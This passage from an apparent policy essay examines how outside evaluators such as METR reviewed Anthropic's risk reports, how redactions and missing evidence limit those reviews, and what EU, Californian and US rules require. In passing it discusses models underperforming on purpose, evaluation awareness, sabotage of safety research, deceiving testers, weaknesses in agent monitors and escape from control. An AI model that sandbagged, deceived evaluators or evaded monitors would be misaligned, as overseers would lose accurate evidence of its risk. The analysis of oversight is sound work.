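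METR also tried to check the answers with people who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person before publication, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview can't establish much, but employees could also read the checklist internally, so one of them might have exposed a false answer.

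METR published its questions but not Anthropic's replies. Readers know, for example, that METR asked whether the model had ever underperformed on purpose during training, but they don't know whether Anthropic could say that it hadn't.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in the company's own report. According to Anthropic (2025), the company removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable.

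Only two sets of redacted details mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than its predecessor. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report now mentions that Anthropic shared this information. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence they are missing and can connect it to the claim that Opus 4.1 is no more dangerous than Opus 4. This is close to a gap declaration, except that it came with the verdict instead of before it. METR also said it could not directly verify the computing estimates, so it was relying on Anthropic for them.

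METR agreed that the risk was low. It recorded three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft. One significant disagreement was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. METR thought that difficulty could depend heavily on the company's precautions.

METR rated the adequacy of information separately for most of the claims, which is more helpful than a single remark about limitations. But it only asked whether the evidence was clearly explained or contained ambiguities that Anthropic could easily resolve by sharing more. A claim could be rated "sufficient" even though important evidence was missing, as long as nobody could easily supply it. METR went further in its advice to Anthropic, recommending that the company identify the critical evidence, meaning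 evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because of a nondisclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not seek to approve the conclusions.

### Two reviews in spring 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same approach to Claude Opus 4.6 in March. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak. METR was concerned about evaluation awareness. It had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, which suggested that the assessment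 might have missed more.

METR reviewed Anthropic's original report of 11 February and a revised version of 3 March, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This is good advice because a developer can fix its argument after seeing a reviewer's objections, and someone who reads only the revised version can't tell how well the developer reasoned on its own.

In May, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, might automate research and development. This time METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few participants, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a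 "no", and earlier METR research had found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

That mistake treated missing information as evidence. Suppose ten engineers are asked whether Heron could replace a junior colleague. Nine say no and one leaves the question blank. If the developer reports ten noes, readers will think nobody saw any sign of danger, although the tenth engineer may have skipped the question because the answer was "possibly". A single yes could be the most important response in a survey meant to catch an early warning.

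The May review also shows why counting redactions is a poor way to measure openness: a summary of unpublished evidence can look complete, with no redactions to show readers where something is missing. In the updated review, METR noted that the report contained no specific redactions to comment on. Yet the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which the report only summarised. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

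### Rejecting the evidence and accepting the conclusion

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's report to rely on, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

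The two judgments are consistent because METR was answering two questions: whether the evidence in the report established that the risk was very low, and whether the risk was very low given everything METR knew by May. METR could find the report's reasoning inadequate and still reach the same conclusion from other evidence.

The answers can differ in Heron's case. After Heron fails the intrusion test, the chance that it is dangerous is 8.4%, above the developer's 5% limit. Suppose the developer releases it anyway and nothing happens for three months. Assume that 60% of dangerous models would have caused a noticeable incident by then, and that safe models never would. Of the models that failed the test in the earlier example, 28 of the 70 dangerous ones and all 760 safe ones would have caused no noticeable incident, so the chance that Heron is dangerous falls to 3.6%. A reviewer can then say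 that the test did not justify the developer's claim, but that the risk is now probably within the limit.

Evidence from public use without a major incident comes too late to justify a release, since the developer gets it only by taking the risk. METR's March review also relied on such evidence. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A lack of known incidents is also informative only if people would have noticed a problem. Outsiders would probably notice a spectacular failure, but they might not learn for months that a company had automated much of its own research.

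A reviewer who agrees with a developer's conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate should say both in the same sentence. METR reached this kind of split verdict, and a developer or a critic could truthfully quote only the part that suited them.

### Two reviews of the same report

In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

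METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, and METR said its review described every redaction important to its conclusions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

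Access to the private version made a difference here. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it didn't show readers how small the margin was.

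| Review | Confidential evidence METR used | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, checklist answers, interviews | The checklist answers and some technical details, a few of them important |
| March 2026 | Full report, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Five passages of the report |
| May 2026 | Some internal evidence, partly from earlier collaborations | The evidence behind several of the report's summaries |
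| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Nothing that METR had wanted to include |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Redacted details, which METR described |

The October 2026 review reports the fewest redactions but is probably based on the least evidence. A reviewer with little access has little confidential information to redact, so readers who took redactions as a sign of unreliability would often trust the review based on less evidence.

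### The acceleration assessment

METR's second publication of 5 November was a full assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, who were based at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

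METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

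| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

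METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, a company working at twice its old pace would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can see how much the estimate depends on the method, but much less of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from using confidential details to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said the table and descriptions elsewhere in the report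 covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

A table like this cannot replace the evidence, but it is much better than a general warning. Someone who later gets permission to see more, such as a regulator or a second reviewer, has a list of what to ask for. If METR had quietly left a topic out, anyone at Anthropic or METR who knew the evidence could point out the omission.

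METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because another competent team might have reached a different answer from the same documents. If the missing evidence were a simple count, they would need to trust only METR's honesty. A reviewer can help most with ambiguous evidence by giving the estimate it would have reached from the published material alone, as in the imaginary statement for Heron.

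The qualifications were easy to lose even without redaction. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerned progress on well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how well the evidence applies to more complex work.

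### Parliament's request for the full report

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

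Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger, because rival developers would learn nothing from a report that stayed confidential. A leak is still a reasonable worry, since every additional copy has to be protected. METR's *Updates* include a notice from August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

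Committee members would also struggle to interpret evidence that specialists disagree about. It might be better for both sides if the committee appointed a technical adviser to read the full report at Anthropic's offices and then say whether METR's conclusions were reasonable. The public would get a second opinion without any copy leaving the building.

### Companies that could leave silently

METR's arrangements with several companies at once raise a further problem, because readers may not know which companies are missing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies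 had no right to approve. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements.

However, any company could leave before approving the release of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth withdrew after seeing a draft. The usual argument for being suspicious of silence doesn't apply to such a company, because it works only when people can see who is silent. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, those that remain will also make the industry look safer than it is.

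METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment. Companies removed some details that supported its main claims, and METR did not note each removal. This is a reasonable way to keep a report readable, but it means that "no important redactions" is a weaker assurance than some readers will assume.

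METR was unusually candid in saying that it depends on good working relations with the companies and that this affected both the design of the process and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Letting companies withdraw silently probably made it easier to recruit them for a first attempt. In later rounds, it would be better to announce the participants at the start and report any withdrawal, though not necessarily the reason. Some companies might then refuse to join, but their refusal would at least be visible.

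### Embedded evaluators

By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish than METR.

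In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Working inside a company can help an evaluator find missing evidence that an outsider would not think to ask about. An evaluator who sends a list of questions gets answers only to those questions, while one who can search documents and talk informally with engineers may come across a failed experiment that nobody had thought to mention. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

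Deeper access would not close the gap between evaluators and the public. Anthropic would have the same reasons to redact however much its evaluators saw, and they would see more that they could not publish. Deeper access also changes why evidence is likely to be missing. If a small team can look at almost anything, it will lack much of the missing evidence because it had no time to look for it. An embedded team should therefore list in its report the areas it left unexamined, and a team working under an agreed scope should state what fell outside it. If the company delays publication, the team should also state when it reached its findings, since a warning may appear only after the model is in use.

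### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the industry is talking about auditors too early. Companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra thinks the greatest need is for much more evidence, and that outside investigators should publish as much of theirs as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

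Cotra proposes a demanding standard. Outside scientists will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and decide difficult scientific questions for themselves rather than rely on the evaluator's judgment. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for which it published its methods but not its prompts or code. The acceleration assessment fell far short of the standard because most of its best evidence was redacted.

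Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Scientists with no stake in a company's success could join the debate about standards. And the public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The expected benefit to other companies conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting. When a company learns how a competitor monitors its models for misbehaviour, everyone is probably safer. But evidence about how AI speeds up research might show a competitor how to do the same, and Anthropic says it wants to prevent this. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for evidence about safeguards and weakest for the kind Anthropic removed from the acceleration assessment. A company could still use that distinction as an excuse to withhold other evidence, since it decides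 for itself what would help its rivals. An outside reviewer's opinion on each redaction, like the one METR gave in 2025, offers some protection against this.

Publication could also reduce how much evidence reviewers see. Anthropic showed METR its confidential records on the understanding that METR would not reveal them. As long as participation is voluntary, a company that expects full publication can show less. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will make perfect transparency impossible. For a voluntary review, it seems sensible to publish whatever is safe to release, describe what is withheld, and let a second expert read it in confidence.

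### Whether METR is a meaningful check

One reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". A company that dislikes METR's conclusions can end the arrangement and look for another reviewer, while METR would lose the access its reviews depend on. On this view, METR's reviews mostly lend credibility to the companies. This could happen without any dishonesty if METR gave the company the benefit of the doubt slightly too often in many small decisions about wording and redactions.

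METR can partly answer doubts about its independence. It is funded by donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need developers' money, although it uses the model access they provide. It has also published findings that developers can't have welcomed. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and said in November that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. In separate exercises, METR staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

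Those findings show that METR will criticise a company's reasoning in public, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought a model was dangerous and Anthropic wanted to keep using it. None of the reviews tested that, because METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026 that the catastrophic risk in question was low. In such a dispute, both sides would have much more to lose, and Anthropic would have a stronger reason to redact, delay or choose another reviewer.

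METR also tends to publish its reviews after the decisions they concern. People had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR published its March review, and the November review covered models that Anthropic had in July. A late review can still improve the next risk report, as METR's objections did several times. To influence a release, a reviewer would need to receive the evidence, and have the right to publish a list of what is missing, before the company decides.

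## What laws, codes and standards require

Neither the EU nor California gives an outside reviewer the right to publish a list of missing evidence before a company releases a model, and neither requires the company to write one. The EU comes closer. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must leave a margin for what they don't know, but they don't have to list the unknowns. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) barely addresses the subject. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is optional. *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes a much stricter rule.

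| Rule | Who reports gaps | When | To whom | What follows from a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, report on a model | The developer, in part | With the verdict, around the time of release | The EU's AI Office | A wider safety margin, and no release if the risk is then unacceptable |
| EU code, report on a serious incident | The developer | Within days of learning of the model's involvement | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Further reports until the facts are in |
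| SB 53 | Nobody | No duty | No duty | A penalty only if the omission makes a statement misleading |
| NIST's draft guidance | Evaluators who choose to follow it | With the results | Readers of the results | Nothing |
| *Declare and Justify* | The developer | Before development continues | Outside experts and the public | Development stops if the justification is inadequate |

### The EU's Model Reports

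Developers can use the code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, or they can show compliance in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed during drafting that it would cover 5 to 15 companies.

A developer that signs the code must send a Model Report on each new model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must justify "why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Systemic risks include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The developer must also give "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would no longer hold. This requirement resembles STREAM's question about what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Heron's developer might answer that its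 justification would fail if someone published a reliable way to bypass Heron's refusals.

The code requires the developer to supply all relevant test results, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the access and resources its evaluators had. An official could work out many of the gaps from this. But the code requires "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions" only about how people will use the model, not about the tests. The developer must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when its abilities are fully elicited. This would be difficult for Heron's developer if it had never tested Heron without refusal training, and the code doesn't specify what to write in that case.

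The timing is also a weakness. The report is due by the day of release, but the developer may send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report straight away. The interim report must justify the release but need not include the test results. Officials could therefore read the justification three weeks before the evidence, whereas a gap declaration is meant to disclose what evidence is missing before the assessment. The public may get only a summary, without details the developer considers sensitive.

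### A margin for what the developer doesn't know

Missing evidence has its clearest effect through Measure 4.1 of the code, which requires a developer to add a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The code gives weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments as examples, so a developer whose earlier tests underestimated its models should widen the margin. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

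That is a real consequence, but the developer chooses the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". Suppose Heron's developer lowers its limit from 10 solved tasks to 7. Heron's score of 5 still passes, although it could be as high as 19 if Heron can solve the 14 tasks it refused. The developer must describe the margin in the Model Report, but an official who reads that the margin is three tasks can't tell whether the developer judged the refusals unimportant or never noticed them. A list of what the margin is supposed to cover would let the official tell which.

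### Rules that try to prevent gaps

Most of Appendix 3 of the code is meant to ensure that the evidence exists. Evaluations must be reproducible, accurate in the test setting, and a good guide to behaviour outside it. Developers must use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deceives its testers. At a minimum, these techniques must get as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could.

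Under the code, evaluators should have suitable access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. It also calls for enough engineering support to find and fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". A developer that followed this properly would not have published Heron's score of 5 as it stood.

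The code requires developers to account for one specific piece of missing evidence when they judge risk. A developer that has searched early and still cannot find a qualified outside evaluator must "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" in that judgment, and must explain in its Model Report why it had no evaluator. Most of the other requirements have no such fallback. A developer that allowed only 8 days for testing, for example, may simply have broken its commitment, which gives it a reason not to draw attention to the short testing period.

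The clearest duty to declare missing information is in the code's rules on serious incidents, such as a death or a major cyberattack involving a model. The code lists nine things to report, including the chain of events and the root cause. Developers that "do not yet have certain relevant information" from the list must say so in their reports. The initial report, which covers seven of the nine items, is normally due between 2 and 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

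This would also be a sensible template for Model Reports. It has a fixed list of evidence, a duty to admit what is missing and a date for the next update. The European Commission would need to add only a sentence or two to the rules on Model Reports, though it should also ask which conclusion each missing item affects.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since the code is voluntary, those fines are for breaching the AI Act itself.

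The AI Office's power to request information is probably its most useful power for dealing with missing evidence, because it can ask for a result that a Model Report leaves out. Developers that sign the code must also keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. But officials have to know what to ask for, and they have limited time to find out. The code's chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and noted separately that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. A short list of gaps at the front of each Model Report would save officials a lot of work.

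### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these large developers releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It does not have to list what the assessments lacked. Heron's developer could satisfy this requirement by reporting that Heron solved 5 of 40 tasks against a limit of 10 and that an outside evaluator took part.

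A more promising clause forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". A summary that omitted Heron's 14 refusals might well be misleading. But the ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the law may be harder on a developer that finds a gap and hides it than on one that avoids looking. A developer that read the transcripts and kept quiet about the refusals would have trouble using the good-faith defence, while one that never read them would have a better chance, unless the state could show that failing to read them was itself unreasonable.

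SB 53 also requires part of a redaction statement. A developer that removes information from a published document must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the original for five years. The developer does not have to say whether its conclusions depend on the missing passage. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can often leave evidence out without redacting anything.

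Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers are also forbidden to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for missing evidence, since outsiders can't easily spot a test that nobody mentioned. Employees can, and SB 53 protects risk staff who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. But failing to disclose a gap is not in itself a violation, so to be protected, an employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the undisclosed gap made the company's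 statements misleading, broke some other duty or pointed to a substantial danger.

SB 53 can make a gap declaration enforceable only if a developer commits to one in its own framework. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they face the same penalty for not following it as for not publishing it. If Heron's developer promised in its framework to list missing evidence before every release decision, California could penalize it for breaking that promise. But the law gives companies no particular reason to make such a promise, and they can drop it later by publishing the change with a justification.

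### NIST's guidance

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for people who run automated tests of language models. The guidance is stated to be for "voluntary adoption", so it can't require anyone to list gaps in their evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft advises evaluators to state their uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising beyond what they tested. An evaluator who followed this advice would report that the release version of Heron did badly on 40 tasks, without claiming that Heron can't break into a corporate network.

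A report can state its uncertainty and still leave a gap undeclared. NIST has also published statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty in test scores more precisely, which it illustrates with 22 models and three benchmarks. Heron solved 5 of 40 tasks, and a standard 95% confidence interval around that score extends from about 2 tasks to about 10. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that Heron could have solved the tasks it refused, which means the true figure might be 19.

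NIST's outline for a broader standard on AI testing comes closer to the problem. It recognises that some characteristics may be "testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice", and calls for governance processes to help organisations choose the best approach. It would help if those processes included recording each test that an organisation decided was infeasible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover the interpretation of results in its guidance on automated testing, although that is the stage where missing results cause the most harm.

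### The bills before Congress

Three proposals to regulate frontier AI, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The article does not describe any of them as requiring a list of missing evidence.

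Proposed laws could change whether missing evidence hurts the developer or the regulator. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a regulator without Heron's elicitation records might be able to withhold approval until it received them. If the regulator instead had to show that Heron was dangerous before acting, the missing records would help the developer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, where they might find the records themselves.

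### Declare and Justify

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to "require AI developers to publish a list of the assumptions being made" in their evaluations, with a justification for each. Outside experts would review the justifications. For high-risk systems, they say development should stop if the experts do not judge the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". Developers could withhold details that would give attackers new ideas. An assumption that a developer can't justify usually means that some evidence is missing, though an assumption isn't quite the same as a gap.

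For existing models, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify three assumptions in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. One is that the evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm. For misuse, evaluators must think of everything an attacker would, which may be possible with help from specialists but is much harder if the attacker is a government. A model acting on its own may notice methods that no human would. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

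Another assumption is that a model that fails the stand-in tasks could not cause the real harm. This holds only if causing the harm requires being able to do the tasks. If Heron could get into a network by persuading an employee to give up a password, its failure at technical intrusion tasks would be little evidence that it couldn't break in. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify this assumption for misuse if they understand attackers' methods well enough, but see no clear way to justify it for a model that acts on its own.

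The remaining assumption is that testers have adequately drawn out the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how wrong it can be. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a better scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Further training can bring out hidden abilities when people have examples to train on, but nobody has examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

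The EU code has the same problem. It requires elicitation to match, at a minimum, the relevant attackers and the model's expected use. When the danger is a model escaping control, there may be no attacker to match, so the developer has to rely mainly on state-of-the-art methods. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that no current method can show that elicitation was complete, a developer could fully follow the code's Appendix 3 and still lack the evidence it needs.

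*Declare and Justify* adds seven assumptions for developers who want to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. Developers usually look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For the prediction to hold, they must have foreseen the next model's threats, designed valid tests for the precursors and elicited them fully. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous abilities and appear early enough for a test to catch them. Developers must also track everything that makes models more capable and forecast accurately from it. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible if developers report honestly. They don't think anyone can currently rigorously justify relying on precursors, because a single improvement might produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together, leaving no time for a warning.

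### Whether the rule amounts to a halt

One objection is that developers could justify few of these ten assumptions today, so a rule that looks like a transparency measure would stop frontier development. Many legislators who support disclosure would not vote to stop development.

*Declare and Justify* doesn't reply directly, but it comes closest when it advises against anyone using test results to argue that a model is safe unless the developer has justified the assumptions behind them. Barnett and Thiergart also limit the strictest test to high-risk systems and describe the proposal as "a practical measure to enhance transparency". They imply that passing tests is no reason to continue if the developer can't show that those tests would detect a dangerous model. On this view, the lack of evidence justifies the halt, and the rule only makes that lack visible.

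That answer is consistent, but it shows only that the tests can't support a claim of safety. Whether stopping is better than continuing under strong safeguards depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be. The proposal is also aimed at safety cases that rely on capability evaluations. A developer might instead argue that it could contain even a dangerous model, though the experts would presumably want to see the assumptions behind that argument too.

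Lawmakers could require developers to publish their assumptions and submit them to outside experts now. The penalty for not justifying the assumptions behind a test could be less than a halt, with the developer barred from citing that test in support of release. Lawmakers could reserve the halt for models whose possible scores extend past a danger threshold. The paperwork would not be much of an obstacle, since OpenAI answered METR's most critical questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within five days. Finding enough independent experts to check the answers would be harder.

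### Matching the conclusion to the evidence

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a milder consequence. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) limit how strong a conclusion an auditor can draw from a given amount of evidence. Unlike the three access levels for capability evaluations, AALs cover the whole company as well as the model.

| Level | Evidence | Example of a conclusion it could support | What the auditor could still miss |
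|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with the model and limited internal information | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, internal documents and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample |
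| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, with full access to models and records | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including inspections of hardware | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

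Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

The levels give readers a quick idea of what an audit could have missed. This helps because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company. For example, an auditor might establish that the public version of Heron is well controlled while staff use a version without refusal training that nobody has examined. But the last column of the table is the same for every audit at a given level, so auditors still need to report what was missing in each case. Brundage and colleagues want them to state their assumptions and the conditions under which their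 findings remain valid. If a key assumption stops being true, the finding should lapse automatically.

They also recommend that auditors "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, and cite the financial standards ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. This goes somewhat further than those standards, because missing evidence alone never leads a financial auditor to an adverse opinion. For AI, the stronger response may be reasonable when the company has no plausible security reason for refusing, but auditors should present it as a new rule, not as established practice.

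The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is much less demanding. It describes what member companies do or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards", and attaches no consequence to missing evidence. The Forum says that good assessments "maintain transparency about limitations and uncertainties", and that reviewers of a company's safety argument should look for unstated assumptions and for places where the company treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It adds that reviews of test methods are most valuable early on, when the designers can still improve the tests. This is a good reason to list gaps before the verdict, although the guidance doesn't recommend doing so.

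The two approaches differ most over access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see enough to satisfy a sceptical outsider. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and developers decide when and how deeply to involve them. Heron's developer could decide that an assessor did not need the elicitation records, and an assessor who never learned the records existed could not report them as missing.

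## Boilerplate lists and other ways the practice fails

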